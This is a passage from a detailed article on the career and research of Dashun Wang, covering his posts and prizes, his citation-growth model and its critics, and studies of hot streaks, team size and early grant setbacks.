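# Dashun Wang: career and research in the science of science

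## Education, posts and honors

Dashun Wang is a physicist by training who holds a chair at the Kellogg School of Management, the business school of Northwestern University in Evanston, Illinois. He studies how science works, a field called the science of science, using large records of papers, citations, grants, patents and careers. Researchers commonly count a paper's citations, the references to it in later papers, as a rough measure of its influence. Many of the field's methods come from network science, the study of systems as sets of nodes and links. The nodes can be papers linked by citations, or people linked by having written a paper together.

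Researchers in the science of science ask questions such as how long a paper will keep attracting citations and whether scientists do their best work early in life. Wang came to these questions from physics and worked in a corporate laboratory and a college of information science before joining a department of management.

### Physics in Shanghai and Boston

Wang earned a B.Sc. in physics from Fudan University in Shanghai in July 2007. He then moved to Northeastern University in Boston on a graduate scholarship, earning an M.Sc. in May 2009 and finishing his Ph.D. in June 2013, according to his curriculum vitae (Wang, 2024). His supervisor was Albert-László Barabási, a physicist and leading figure in network science. With Barabási and the physicist Chaoming Song, Wang published a model in 2013 of how a paper gathers citations over time.

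He titled his thesis "Statistical Physics in the Era of Big Data". Statistical physics explains the behavior of matter in bulk, such as the pressure of a gas, from the average effect of particles too numerous to track individually. The same approach works for people when the records are large enough. Several million decisions by scientists about which papers to cite may together follow a fairly simple curve, even though nobody can predict whether a particular scientist will cite a particular paper next year. As a student, Wang applied the idea well beyond science. One of his 2011 papers deals with how populations respond to large emergencies, and another from that year deals with human movement and social ties.

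From March 2009 until he graduated, Wang was also a research associate at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston. He describes this on his website as an affiliation he held alongside his doctoral work. It seems to have had little effect on his research, since his publications from those years concern mobility, social networks and citations, and none is about cancer.

### IBM and Penn State

Wang interned at IBM's T.J. Watson Research Center in the summers of 2010 and 2011. He joined its research staff in July 2013 and stayed until December 2014. His main publication on online ratings from this period is "Quantifying Herding Effects in Crowd Wisdom", which he wrote with Ting Wang and Fei Wang for a 2014 data-mining conference.

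Herding is the tendency of people to follow the judgments they have just seen. An average star rating on a shopping site is a good guide to quality if buyers judge independently, because one buyer's excess enthusiasm offsets another's bad mood. But buyers usually see the current average before they add to it. Suppose the first three reviewers of a mediocre kettle happen to be generous. The fourth sees five stars, doubts her own impression and gives four stars instead of three, so the early ratings continue to inflate the average. The displayed average then reflects both the kettle's quality and the influence of earlier ratings. An analyst can, at least in principle, separate the two by looking at the order in which ratings arrived, because quality affects every rating alike, while the influence of earlier ratings varies with the average displayed at the time. The analyst can then estimate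 that influence and correct the score for it.

Wang and Ting Wang also wrote a version for the journal *Big Data*, using the title to warn that Amazon's ratings might mislead shoppers. The problem was close to Dashun Wang's doctoral subject, because a citation count is also a kind of public score, and scientists are more likely to find, read and cite a paper that others have already cited.

His other line of work at IBM was computational creativity, the design of programs that generate new things, such as dishes, and pick out the promising ones. Wang and six coauthors wrote a 2014 conference paper on where companies might apply such programs, and he was one of five inventors on a filing for "contextual recipe recommendation". He lists that filing as a U.S. patent issued in May 2016, and another, on herding in rating systems, as a patent issued that March. The numbers he gives start with the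 year and have eleven digits, the U.S. patent office's format for published applications, so the dates probably mark publication and not the grant of a patent. IBM Research gave him its Invention Achievement Award, an in-house honor, in 2014.

In January 2015 Wang became an assistant professor in the College of Information Sciences and Technology at Pennsylvania State University. The college's publicity suggests that it took an interest in the science of science earlier than most universities. Penn State's *IST researchers at the forefront of the 'science of science'* features Wang and the computer scientist C. Lee Giles, and describes their data as hundreds of millions of objects, made up of research articles, informal text on the web, patents and products. Giles later co-authored work on careers with Wang.

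Much of what Wang published at Penn State was about scientists. He contributed to "A Century of Physics", a 2015 article in *Nature Physics*, and wrote a 2016 conference paper on creativity in science with Ting Wang, his co-author from the herding study. He also won an Air Force grant for "Modeling and Predicting Individual Scientific Impact". He had modeled single papers in 2013 and now wanted to do something similar for the people who write them. Campus Technology's *Penn State Researcher Wins Funds To Apply Big Data* (2016) quotes a description of his research as using models and data-driven metrics "to understand how science works". He left for Northwestern in the summer of 2016, after 19 months.

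### A physicist in a business school

The Kellogg School of Management appointed Wang associate professor of management and organizations in August 2016, with a courtesy post in industrial engineering at Northwestern's McCormick School of Engineering. He received tenure in September 2020 and became a full professor a year later. He has been the Kellogg Chair of Technology since 2024, according to the school's *Dashun Wang*. He founded the Center for Science of Science and Innovation (CSSI) at Kellogg in 2019 and has since helped found two more institutes there.

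Wang has said that his move from physics to management seemed odd to him. In *2019 Best 40 Under 40 Professors*, a profile for the business-school news site Poets&Quants (Allen, 2019), he called himself "a recovering physicist in a business school" and said, "I really didn't know what it means to be a business school professor." Colleagues he trusted had repeatedly assured him that he would suit an MBA classroom, but he said he knew he wanted the job only when he first walked into the room to teach.

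Kellogg's descriptions of Wang's methods and teaching suggest why it appointed him more clearly than any account of the appointment does. Taryn Tawoda, a spokesperson for the school, wrote in its nomination that he combined statistical physics, artificial intelligence and computational social science, the study of social behavior through large data sets and computation. She wrote that his tools help predict social interactions and human mobility as well as scientific impact, and most of this is useful to a school of management. The catalogue entry for Winning with Networks, a course for executives, opens with an IBM survey in which more than 1,500 chief executives ranked complexity as their top challenge, and it presents network models as part of the answer.

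Brian Uzzi, a Kellogg professor of leadership who also studies science and teams, developed a version of that course with Wang. The two also wrote "Science of Science", a 2018 review of the field in *Science*, with 12 co-authors. Uzzi told Poets&Quants that Wang's class on social dynamics and network analytics was oversubscribed by up to 20 percent each quarter. Wang said the hardest part of teaching it was making mathematical ideas clear to MBA students without giving up rigor.

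Wang was an adjunct in Northeastern's physics department until June 2019, and he holds a courtesy appointment in Northwestern's Department of Physics and Astronomy. He also held roles at two organizations that fund research, and funding decisions became one of his main subjects. He was a special volunteer at the National Institutes of Health from 2016 to 2021 and a science advisor to the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic organization, in 2018 and 2019.

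### Research awards and prizes

In January 2016, Wang won a grant from the Young Investigator program of the Air Force Office of Scientific Research (AFOSR), which funds basic research. The program is for scientists within five years of the doctorate and selects them on their proposals for future work. According to the agency's *AFOSR awards grants to 56 scientists and engineers* (2016), it chose 56 people from more than 265 proposals, or roughly one in five, and promised them about $20.6 million over three years. Wang's share was $359,716, close to the average. Most of the other winners proposed work on subjects such as materials, fluids and robots; a project on the careers of scientists was unusual for the Air Force to fund.

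Two more of his listed honors are also research funding. In 2019 he became lead investigator on a $5 million award from Minerva, the Department of Defense's social science program, and in 2023 Amazon gave a $70,000 research award to a project he co-led.

Scholarly societies gave Wang three prizes for published research, all reserved for younger researchers. The first came in 2020 from the Complex Systems Society, whose members study systems with many interacting parts, from ecosystems to cities. Its junior award, for people up to ten years past the doctorate, went to Wang and his frequent co-author Roberta Sinatra for "pioneer contributions to the science of science and success" (Complex Systems Society, *Junior scientific award*).

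In 2021 he won the Erdős–Rényi Prize, which the Network Science Society awards each year to a network scientist under 40. The society cited his theoretical research and its applications in computational social science, with emphasis on the science of science. This is probably the most telling of the three honors. The University of Vermont's *Laurent Hébert-Dufresne Wins 2026 Erdős–Rényi Prize* describes the prize as widely regarded as the field's top honor for early-career researchers. Vermont was praising its own winner, but the list of past recipients supports that description. Song, who worked with Wang on the citation model, won the prize in 2015 while at Miami (*College of Arts & Sciences Assistant Professor Wins 2015 Erdős–Rényi Prize*, 2015).

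In 2023, the German Physical Society gave Wang its Young Scientist Award for Socio- and Econophysics, worth 7,500 euros. According to the society's *Young Scientist Award for Socio- and Econophysics (sponsored by CFM)*, the award is for work that uses physical methods to understand social and economic problems, which fairly describes Wang's career. The other winner for 2022/23 was Fariba Karimi, who studies how networks marginalize some groups. Wang's prize talk was titled "Initial Progress on the Science of Science". In the abstract, printed in the society's *Award Session* (2023), he wrote that people in the field study projects that fail as well as those that succeed, and said he would cover both the field's promise and its limitations.

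The Lagrange Prize, which Wang received in Turin on November 3, 2026, is a more senior award. Fondazione CRT, an Italian foundation, established it for research on complex systems, and the ISI Foundation, a research institute, coordinates it. Earlier winners include Giorgio Parisi, a Nobel laureate in physics, and the mathematician Yakov Sinai, both far past the early-career stage. The 2025 prize went to Iyad Rahwan for research on how artificial intelligence and digital media shape human behavior (ISI Foundation, *Lagrange Prize*, 2025).

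The Northwestern Innovation Institute's announcement, *Northwestern’s Dashun Wang Receives 2026 Lagrange Prize*, connects the award with his findings on bursts of success in careers, on small and large teams, and on AI in grant writing. Wang directs the institute, so this selection shows how his own institute sees the work, not necessarily why the jury chose him. He said he saw the prize as a sign that his field now belongs to a "broader intellectual tradition of studying complex systems", and he credited his students, colleagues, mentors and collaborators.

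These prizes come from a fairly small research community. Of the 15 people who won the Erdős–Rényi Prize between 2012 and 2026, six have also won the German award. Wang has written papers with Rahwan and with Federico Battiston, who, like Wang, has won both of those prizes and the Complex Systems Society's junior award. These ties don't make the honors undeserved, since the leading people in a young field tend to know each other and work together, but they do make the four prizes weaker evidence than four independent judgments would be. The prizes show that specialists in networks and complex systems rate Wang very highly. His list of honors includes no comparable prize from a society of sociologists or economists, who have their own long traditions of studying science.

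### Media lists

Poets&Quants named Wang one of its 40 best business-school professors under 40 in 2019. The nominations it printed, from Kellogg, Uzzi and former students, are mostly about his teaching. Thinkers50, which ranks management thinkers, named him to its 30-person 2021 Radar List for "refreshing ideas on how we think about — and do — science and innovation", as quoted in Northwestern University's *Dashun Wang named to Thinkers50 Radar List*. It also shortlisted him for an award that year.

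Altmetric, a company that tracks how often news outlets and social media mention research, included Wang's paper on team size in its list of the 100 most discussed papers in all of science in 2019, and his paper on the unequal effects of the Covid-19 pandemic on scientists in the 2020 list. The list measures attention, and people argue online about papers they think are wrong as readily as about papers they admire. Both subjects were also of obvious interest to the scientists who discussed them.

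## Doctoral work with Barabási and the model of citation histories

Wang started as a research assistant at Northeastern's Center for Complex Network Research in January 2009. Barabási directed the center and had headed one of the same name at the University of Notre Dame until 2007, according to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2020). Barabási's earlier papers covered the growth of surfaces, the stability of sand castles and how a clapping audience falls into rhythm.

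Barabási became known in 1999 for work on scale-free networks, in which a few nodes have a huge number of links and most have very few. According to Khoury College of Computer Sciences' *Albert-László Barabási*, he then proposed a model to explain why such networks are so common in nature, technology and society. He and his doctoral student Réka Albert based it on preferential attachment, the tendency of new nodes to link to nodes that already have many links. In 2001 he and another student, Ginestra Bianconi, published a version in which nodes also differ in fitness, so that a fitter new node can overtake older ones. Wang later used both ideas to explain citations. Barabási also won the Lagrange Prize in 2011, 15 years before Wang did.

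### Phone records

Two of Wang's early papers at the center used mobile-phone records. A phone company typically logs the time of each call, the two numbers and the tower that carried it, so the records show who talks to whom and roughly where they are. Wang and James Bagrow, a postdoctoral researcher in the group, shared equal credit for "Collective Response of Human Populations to Large-Scale Emergencies", which they published with Barabási in 2011. Phone records are better than surveys for studying behavior in an emergency, because phone companies are already collecting them when the emergency happens, whereas nobody can hand out questionnaires in advance of an unexpected event.

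The other 2011 paper, "Human Mobility, Social Ties, and Link Prediction", is about predicting which people who are not yet in contact will be in contact later. Such predictions usually rely on shared friends. But two people who are often in the same places at the same times also have chances to meet, and phone records let researchers test whether data on movement improves the predictions. Wang returned to the connection between movement and social contact in a 2016 *PNAS* paper, listed in Wang's *Academic Articles*.

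Chaoming Song, a research assistant professor in Barabási's group and one of Wang's co-authors on the link-prediction paper, became his main partner in the work on citations. Citation records resemble phone records, since each citation has a date, a sender and a recipient. In 2012, Wang, Song and Barabási published a one-page item in *Nature*, "Handful of Papers Dominates Citation". Their full model came out in *Science* in October 2013, after Wang had moved to IBM and Song to the University of Miami.

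### Three assumptions and a disputed step

*Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact* (Wang, Song and Barabási, 2013) begins with the problem that journal impact factors and early citation counts are poor predictors of a paper's long-term citations. A journal's impact factor is the average number of citations its papers collect within about two years, but a decade after publication, papers from the same journal may have anywhere from one citation to thousands. Papers with equal counts after five years also often end up with very different totals.

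The authors had data on 463,348 papers that the *Physical Review* journals published between 1893 and 2010. They assumed that three things determine whether a paper gains its next citation.

Preferential attachment came from Barabási's earlier work. Applied to citations, it means a paper's chance of being cited again is proportional to c, the number of citations it already has.

Papers also age, as later work absorbs their ideas. To separate age from popularity, the authors compared papers that had the same number of earlier citations, for instance 20, and recorded how old each was when the next one arrived. The logarithms of those ages followed a bell curve, which means that the ages themselves follow a log-normal curve, with a quick rise and a long tail:

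P(t) = [1 / (σt√(2π))] · exp[−(ln t − μ)² / (2σ²)]

Here t is the time since publication. Wang and his coauthors called μ immediacy, because it sets how soon a paper attracts attention, and σ longevity, because it sets how slowly that attention fades.

Fitness, η, covers the remaining differences between papers. Wang and his coauthors did not try to judge quality, which would have been impossible. They treated fitness as a measure of how the research community responds to a paper, so nobody can know a paper's fitness until other scientists have begun to cite it.

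Multiplying the three gives the chance that a new paper will cite this one:

Π(t) ∝ η · c(t) · P(t)

To get from a chance to a count, the authors needed to know how many new papers there are to do the citing. The scientific literature has doubled roughly every 12 years for more than a century, according to Wang and Barabási (2021), in *The Science of Science*, and each new paper cites some average number of earlier ones, m. The authors set m at 30 and reported that the choice didn't affect their results. The paper's citations then grow at the rate

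dc/dt = λ · c · P(t)

where λ, the relative fitness, is η multiplied by the growth rate of the literature and divided by a constant that allows for competition from other papers. The equation works like compound interest at a rate that rises after publication and later sinks toward zero.

However, every paper starts with no citations, and the equation, taken literally, keeps it at zero forever. *Comment on "Quantifying Long-term Scientific Impact"* (2014), by Jin-Li Guo and Qi Suo of the University of Shanghai for Science and Technology, traced the problem to a substitution between equations S5 and S6 of the article's supplement. Wang, Song and Barabási had written c as m(f − 1), where f is an unknown function, and then dropped the −1. Guo and Suo showed that with the −1 restored, the only solution is that no paper ever receives a citation.

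They were right about the algebra, but the damage is small. Losing the −1 has the same effect as giving each paper an opening balance of m citations:

dc/dt = λ · (c + m) · P(t)

Dividing both sides by c + m and integrating from publication to time t gives ln(1 + c/m) = λ · Φ((ln t − μ)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. Solving for c produces exactly the formula in *Science*:

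c(t) = m · [exp(λ · Φ((ln t − μ)/σ)) − 1]

An unsigned technical note, *Long term citation model* (2022), also includes a starting offset and credits a later study with repairing the derivation. The formula and every test of it against data therefore still hold, but the explanation behind it needs to change, because a new paper now attracts citations as if it already had 30. On that reading, popularity makes little difference until a paper's real citations are a sizable fraction of 30. This fits the original article's calculation that, for papers with fewer than about 8.5 lifetime citations, the formula is indistinguishable from one without preferential attachment.

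### One curve, and a worked example

Each paper has its own λ, μ and σ. If the formula is right, plotting ln(1 + c/m)/λ against (ln t − μ)/σ should put every citation history on the single curve Φ. Wang and his coauthors tried this with 7,775 physics papers from 1950 to 1980, all with more than 30 citations in 30 years, and with all the papers that 12 prominent journals published in 1990. In both cases the histories fell together. This is less surprising than it looks in the plots, because three adjustable parameters per paper can fit many histories in which citations rise and then fade.

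As time passes, Φ approaches 1 and the formula reduces to a paper's lifetime total, which the authors called its ultimate impact:

c∞ = m(e^λ − 1)

Immediacy and longevity drop out, so a slow paper and a fast one with equal fitness end up with the same total.

Wang and his coauthors worked through one physics paper, for which they estimated λ = 2.87, μ = 7.38 and σ = 1.2. Since e^2.87 is about 17.64, the paper's lifetime total should be 30 × (17.64 − 1), or about 499 citations. Because λ is in an exponent, small errors in it cause large errors in the forecast. Increasing λ by 10%, to 3.157, increases the total to about 675.

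They also defined an impact time, approximately e^μ, as the characteristic time a paper takes to collect the bulk of its citations. For the example, e^7.38 is about 1,604. The article gives no unit for μ, but days are the only sensible reading, which makes the impact time about 4.4 years. "Bulk" overstates the share collected by then. Φ equals one half at that point, so the formula gives the paper about 96 citations, less than a fifth of its eventual total. The paper would need about 11 years to reach half of that total.

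The distinction between how much and how soon papers are cited helped explain why the impact factors of two journals diverged. In 1998 *Cell* had an impact factor of 38.7 and the *New England Journal of Medicine* had 28.7. Over the next decade *Cell* fell to around 30, while the *New England Journal* reached 50. Wang and his co-authors fitted the formula to each journal as a whole and found that the ultimate impact of a typical *Cell* paper had risen, from 366 citations for 1996 to 573 for 2005. But its impact time had lengthened from 2.4 years to 4, so fewer of the citations arrived early enough to count toward the impact factor. The *New England Journal*'s impact time stayed at about three years while its ultimate impact rose from 300 to 812.

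Wang and his coauthors also compared papers published in 1990 with fitness λ close to 1 from *Cell*, *PNAS* and *Physical Review B*, whose impact factors ranged from about 34 down to 3. The *Cell* papers were cited more at first, but after 20 years the three groups had nearly converged, as the formula predicts. By contrast, the citation counts of papers that all had five to nine citations after two years later diverged. The researchers concluded that fitness measures a paper's long-term impact independently of its journal. But they appear to have estimated fitness from the same long citation histories, so they would have selected the papers partly on their later citation counts, which would itself make those counts similar.

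### The forecasts

Wang and his coauthors also tested the model by forecasting citations, which is harder than fitting past ones. They estimated the three numbers from a paper's first years, used the formula to project its later citations, and put a range around the projection to allow for uncertainty in the estimates. They tested 4,492 *Physical Review* papers from the 1960s, each with at least ten citations in its first five years. Thirty years after publication, the actual count was within the range for 93.5 percent of them. The main text gives this result for forecasts from five years of data, but a figure caption gives it for forecasts from ten, so the forecasts were for either 25 or 20 years ahead.

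The range extended two standard deviations from the most likely count. If forecast errors follow a bell curve, about 95 percent of them should fall inside such a range, so the result shows that Wang and his colleagues estimated their uncertainty about right. It is little evidence that the ranges were narrow enough to be useful. Their comparison with rival formulas is more persuasive. They ran the same test on three standard growth curves, including the Bass model, which marketers use for the spread of new products. With each of those, more than half of the papers collected more citations than the top of the range. The rival curves either make attention rise and fall symmetrically or make it die away too quickly.

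Wang and his coauthors acknowledged that the formula can't account for revivals in citations caused by outside events. The 1957 paper by Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer on superconductivity was losing attention by the mid-1980s, until the discovery of high-temperature superconductors made it relevant again. A 1959 paper on random networks by the mathematicians Erdős and Rényi became widely cited only four decades later, when network science emerged. Wang and Barabási report that papers with such delayed recognition make up more than 7 percent of papers in multidisciplinary journals and 2 to 3 percent in specialized fields like physics. They say a version of the model with a second peak helps predict about 90 percent of the unusual cases. Wang studied this problem with Zhongyang He and Zhen Lei in a 2018 paper on "atypical" citation histories.

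### Critics and a retest

Jian Wang, Mei and Hicks (2014) raised a more damaging objection in *Science*, in *Comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"*. They repeated the analysis and got absurd estimates for 14.75 percent of papers, with μ above 5 and λ above 10. A λ of 10 implies about 660,000 lifetime citations. A μ of 5 is absurd only if the critics measured time in years, in which case it implies an impact time of about 148 years. They concluded that the model forecast a paper's long-term citation count less accurately than using its short-term count as the forecast.

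The likely cause is that the formula can fit five years of steadily rising citations in two ways, as a moderately cited paper near its peak or as a very highly cited paper early in its rise. A little noise in the data can push the estimate toward the second.

Dashun Wang, Song and Barabási replied in the same issue with Hua-Wei Shen, a computer scientist. In their *Response to comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* (2014), they blamed overfitting, meaning that the estimates had followed the noise in a short record. They wrote that standard regularization, which penalizes extreme values, avoids this problem, and that the model itself can identify the papers at risk. They also said that the model beat the short-term count even without regularization, which contradicts the critics.

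In *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited*, Reia and Fontanari (2021) independently retested the model on 4,669 American Physical Society papers from 1960 to 1968, using the same minimum of ten citations in five years. Only about a fifth of the society's papers from that period met it. Reia and Fontanari fitted the model to ten years of data and forecast each paper's citation count 50 years after publication. They also grouped the papers into four classes by the shape of their full citation histories, ignoring how many citations each had received.

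The fastest class made up 36.1 percent of the sample, and its papers had received over half of their 50-year citation total within two years. The best forecast for these papers assumed no further citations after year ten. For the other three classes, the citation model forecast citations clearly better than that assumption and the study's other methods. This mostly supports the model against the claim that a naive count does better, although the critics may have used different papers and shorter records.

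The model fails on the slowest class, the 374 papers (8 percent of the sample) that had received only about 7 percent of their 50-year citation total in the first two years. A paper in this class had roughly a 60 percent chance of being among the most cited tenth of the whole sample. The model's forecasts for the class were off by about 40 percent on average. More data doesn't help, because the formula fitted these papers badly even when Reia and Fontanari gave it all 50 years. Their citations typically speed up around year 20, which a single log-normal rise and fall in attention can't reproduce.

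Wang, Song and Barabási warned that the papers with the greatest long-term impact are the hardest to recognize early, but they suggested that ultimate impact could improve on the measures institutions use to award grants, prizes and bonuses. Reia and Fontanari concluded that early citations are no basis for evaluating papers. They have the better case on evaluation, because a grant committee mainly wants to find the exceptional papers, and a method that works for 71.5 percent of a sample but misses most of the exceptional ones is of little help. The formula has held up well as a description of how attention to ordinary, reasonably well-cited papers rises and fades.

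### Careers and a book

Wang and Song continued to work together, and in 2026 they published a paper in *Physical Review E* on predicting breakthroughs from citation networks. The group also extended its work from single papers to individual scientists. Roberta Sinatra was the first author of "Quantifying the Evolution of Individual Scientific Impact", which she published in *Science* in 2016 with Wang, Pierre Deville, Song and Barabási. She had already worked with Wang on a 2014 study of how scientists' moves between institutions relate to their impact, and on "A Century of Physics".

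The 2016 paper found that a scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence of that person's papers. The odds still vary with age, because scientists publish more at some ages than at others. Someone who publishes 50 papers, 30 of them before turning 45, has a 60 percent chance of having written the most cited one by then. A late peak is unlikely for people who publish less as they get older, but the finding gives no reason to think that their individual papers have become weaker. Wang's later research on hot streaks qualifies this result because it examines how a person's best works cluster together.

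He and Barabási brought much of this research together in *The Science of Science*, which Cambridge University Press published in 2021. The first two parts cover individual careers and collaborations, and the third covers scientific impact. The third part opens in Singapore in 1949 with Derek de Solla Price, a mathematics teacher who kept a college library's set of the *Philosophical Transactions* at his bedside. He sorted the volumes into piles by decade and saw that the piles grew exponentially. Price expected the growth to level off soon after the 1950s, but Wang and Barabási show that it continued.

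## Northwestern studies of hot streaks, team size and early setbacks

Working with Sinatra, Wang found in 2016 that a scientist's most cited paper can come at any point in the sequence of their papers, but this left open whether the second and third most cited papers tend to fall near it. At Northwestern he studied that question with Lu Liu, who was affiliated with both Penn State and Northwestern; Yang Wang, a Northwestern researcher who became a regular collaborator; and Sinatra, Giles and Song. *Nature* published the study in 2018.

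### Hot streaks

In *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2017) collected data on the careers of 3,480 artists, 6,233 film directors and 20,040 scientists. They scored each artwork by its auction price, each film by its IMDb rating, and each paper by its citations after ten years. Then they shuffled the order of works within each career and compared the real careers with the shuffled ones.

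A scientist's two most cited papers appeared back to back 1.57 times as often as expected by chance. The ratio was 1.48 for artists' two most expensive works and 1.42 for directors' two best-rated films. This effect is weaker than the name "hot streak" suggests. In a random ordering of 50 papers, the top two are adjacent 4 percent of the time, and a ratio of 1.57 raises that to about 6 percent. But other pairs of top works clustered too, and real careers had longer unbroken runs of above-median work than shuffled ones. The biggest hit was about as likely to come before the second biggest as after it, which counts somewhat against fame as the explanation, since fame should mostly help later works.

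To find individual streaks, Liu and her co-authors assumed that each person has a typical level of performance, Γ₀, and rises to a higher level, Γ_H, for one stretch of the career:

Γ(t) = Γ_H from the start of the streak to its end, and Γ₀ at all other times

The score of each work varies randomly around whichever level applies. A computer then looks for the two levels, and the start and end of the streak, that best fit a person's record. By this method, 90 percent of the scientists, 91 percent of the artists and 82 percent of the directors had at least one hot streak, and most of these people had only one. Streaks most commonly lasted 3.7 years for scientists, 5.2 for directors and 5.7 for artists, and people produced no more work than usual during them. A streak could start at any point in the sequence of works, which explains the 2016 result. If the best works mostly fall within a streak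 that begins at random, the timing of the single best work will also look random.

The percentages are the weakest part of the study. Almost any uneven record has a stretch that looks better than the rest, and a model with an adjustable start, end and height for the streak will tend to find one. The comparison with shuffled careers avoids this problem, but it shows only that good works cluster on average, not what share of people have a streak. The scores within a career also depend on each other. Several papers from one project may gather citations together, and collectors may pay more for anything from a painter's famous period.

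Liu and colleagues tried other shapes for the rise and fall, including a sudden breakthrough whose effect slowly fades and a gradual climb, as a good collaboration might produce. None fitted the data as well as the simple step. They concluded that a combination of causes was probably responsible and asked readers to treat "hot streak" as a metaphor.

In *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers* (2021), Liu, Wang, Giles and two new co-authors, Nima Dehmamy and Jillian Chown, looked for what comes before a streak. They found that people typically explore a range of styles or topics and then focus on one. The researchers only observed past careers, so they could not show that following this sequence would cause a streak. A scientist who comes across a good idea will naturally drop other projects to pursue it, so the focus may be a result of the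 discovery that starts the streak. A secure job or a large grant could also give someone both the freedom to explore and the means to do better work afterward.

### Team size and the disruption index

In February 2019 Wang published a second *Nature* paper, with Lingfei Wu and the sociologist James Evans. Teams have been replacing lone researchers throughout science and technology, and they studied whether large teams do the same kind of work as small ones. Their 2017 preprint, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, used data on more than 50 million teams. The final version covered over 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014.

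They measured the kind of work with the disruption index, which Funk and Owen-Smith had introduced two years earlier. It depends on what later authors cite. If they cite a paper without citing its sources, the paper has taken the place of what came before. If they cite the paper together with its sources, it has developed existing work. The index is

D = (N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R)

where N_F is the number of later papers that cite only the work itself, N_B is the number that cite both the work and at least one of its sources, and N_R is the number that cite its sources but not the work. Scores run from −1 for purely developing work to 1 for purely disruptive work. Suppose 7 later papers cite only the work, 3 cite it with its sources and 5 cite only the sources. The score is (7 − 3)/15, or about 0.27, which makes the work mildly disruptive.

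Wu, Wang and Evans found that disruption fell steadily as teams grew. Between teams of one and teams of 50, it dropped by 70 percentiles for papers, 30 for patents and 50 for software. *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025) lists 13 checks the original study made on the result for papers. One compared papers by the same author, which matters because people who prefer small teams might simply be more original. Another excluded citations between papers that shared an author.

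The effect looks larger in percentiles than in raw index scores. Most papers score very close to zero, so a tiny change in score can move a paper past millions of others.

### The dispute over reference lists

Alexander Petersen, who co-wrote the 2018 review of the field with Wang, became one of the index's main critics. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) argue in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* that the score depends heavily on how many sources a paper cites. The average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020, and larger teams tend to cite more sources.

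In the worked example, adding references can lower the score even though the research itself is the same. Suppose the authors had added some background references to their paper, and 20 more later papers cite one of those without citing the work. N_R rises from 5 to 25, and the score falls from 0.27 to 4/35, or about 0.11. If two of the seven papers that cited only the work also cite one of the added references, they move from N_F to N_B, and the score falls to (5 − 5)/35, which is zero.

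Petersen and colleagues used a natural experiment in the journal *PNAS*, which in 2011 began publishing some longer articles only online, as *PNAS Plus*. Those articles averaged 57 references, compared with 41 for the others, but were otherwise similar. Their scores were slightly closer to zero, and the longer reference lists accounted for the whole difference. The test ignored the sign of the scores, so it shows that long lists pull scores toward zero but not that they make disruptive papers look like developing ones.

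The critics also analyzed 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015, controlling for references, citations, journal and year. Disruption now rose slightly with team size. The difference between teams of 2 and teams of 25 was 0.09 standard deviations, which they called noise.

Lin, Li and Wu replied that the critics had counted only five years of citations. Small teams' papers often take longer to attract citations, so a short count misses much of their influence. With a five-year window, Lin and colleagues also found a positive relationship, but it turned negative at about ten years when they applied the critics' regression to papers with longer records. Their best evidence comes from 676,831 papers published in 2005, for which the result reversed when they counted twenty years of citations instead of five.

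That reply does not answer the challenge that Huang and Xie (2026) raised in October 2026 in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, a study of 47 million papers. They randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were as short as those of single authors, then recalculated the index. Larger teams then came out as more disruptive, whether citations were counted over 2 years or 30.

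However, deleting references at random can make a developing paper look disruptive by removing its most important source. A single author who lists ten sources has presumably included that source, but ten picked at random from a list of 40 include it only a quarter of the time. Huang and Xie acknowledge that deletion changes which earlier works a paper appears to build on, and they present the exercise as a diagnosis of the index, not as proof of cause.

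They also proposed a replacement that compares a paper with its sources one at a time and averages the results. On this measure, the mean score rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. When a random paper from one of six lists of prizewinners and breakthroughs was paired with a random ordinary paper, the new measure ranked the acclaimed one higher at least 94 percent of the time on every list, compared with between 26 and 79 percent for the original index.

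Lin, Yang and Wu replied within the month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (2026). They cite a 1995 paper reporting a Bose–Einstein condensate, an unusual state of matter, made from sodium atoms just after another group had made one from rubidium. The sodium paper contributed to a Nobel Prize, but it extended the earlier discovery, and the original index gives it −0.55, compared with +0.61 under the replacement. Of 107 Nobel-winning papers that the original index classes as developing, the replacement classes 106 as disruptive.

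The reason is the formula for a single source, which Lin and her co-authors write as (N − 2a)/(N + b). N is the paper's total citations, a is the number of citing papers that also cite the source, and b is the number that cite only the source. If the source is obscure, a and b are both small and the score is close to 1 regardless of how the paper affected later work. Most reference lists contain many obscure sources, so these largely determine the average. The formula also gives higher scores to heavily cited papers, because a large N outweighs a and b. That probably explains part of the measure's success with prizewinning work, and since larger teams tend to receive more citations, it may also explain part of the team result.

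Lin, Yang and Wu then compared papers with equal numbers of references, using 9.4 million articles. Papers by more than one author were still more likely than single-author papers to be among the most strongly developing 5 percent, and the difference was largest for teams of ten or more. This is good evidence for the 2019 claim that large teams develop, but little evidence for the claim that small teams disrupt, because a group can produce more strongly developing papers without producing fewer strongly disruptive ones.

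The two sides had not settled the question by the end of 2026. The claim that small teams disrupt now depends on which measure researchers trust and how long they count citations. Huang and Xie's challenge concerns only scientific papers, so it does not challenge the original results for patents and software.

Wang's public advice was simpler than this evidence justifies. The 2017 preprint recommended supporting both small and large teams, but Wang and Jeanne Brett titled their 2020 article in *Scientific American* "If You Want Creative Solutions, Keep Your Team Small".

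### Near misses at the NIH

Wang also studied what happens to scientists who fail early in their careers. He, Yang Wang and Benjamin Jones, an economist at Kellogg, analyzed applications for the R01, a major research grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) that averaged about $1.3 million over five years. The NIH scores each application and largely funds those above a cutoff, so applicants just above and just below it should be nearly alike.

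*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared 561 narrow winners with 623 near misses among scientists who applied for NIH grants between 1990 and 2005, all within three years of their first NIH application. The groups did not differ significantly on any of 11 characteristics, including earlier publications, citations and institutional standing. Dashun Wang called the two groups "identical twins" in Kellogg Insight's *Early Career Failures Can Make You Stronger in the Long Run*.

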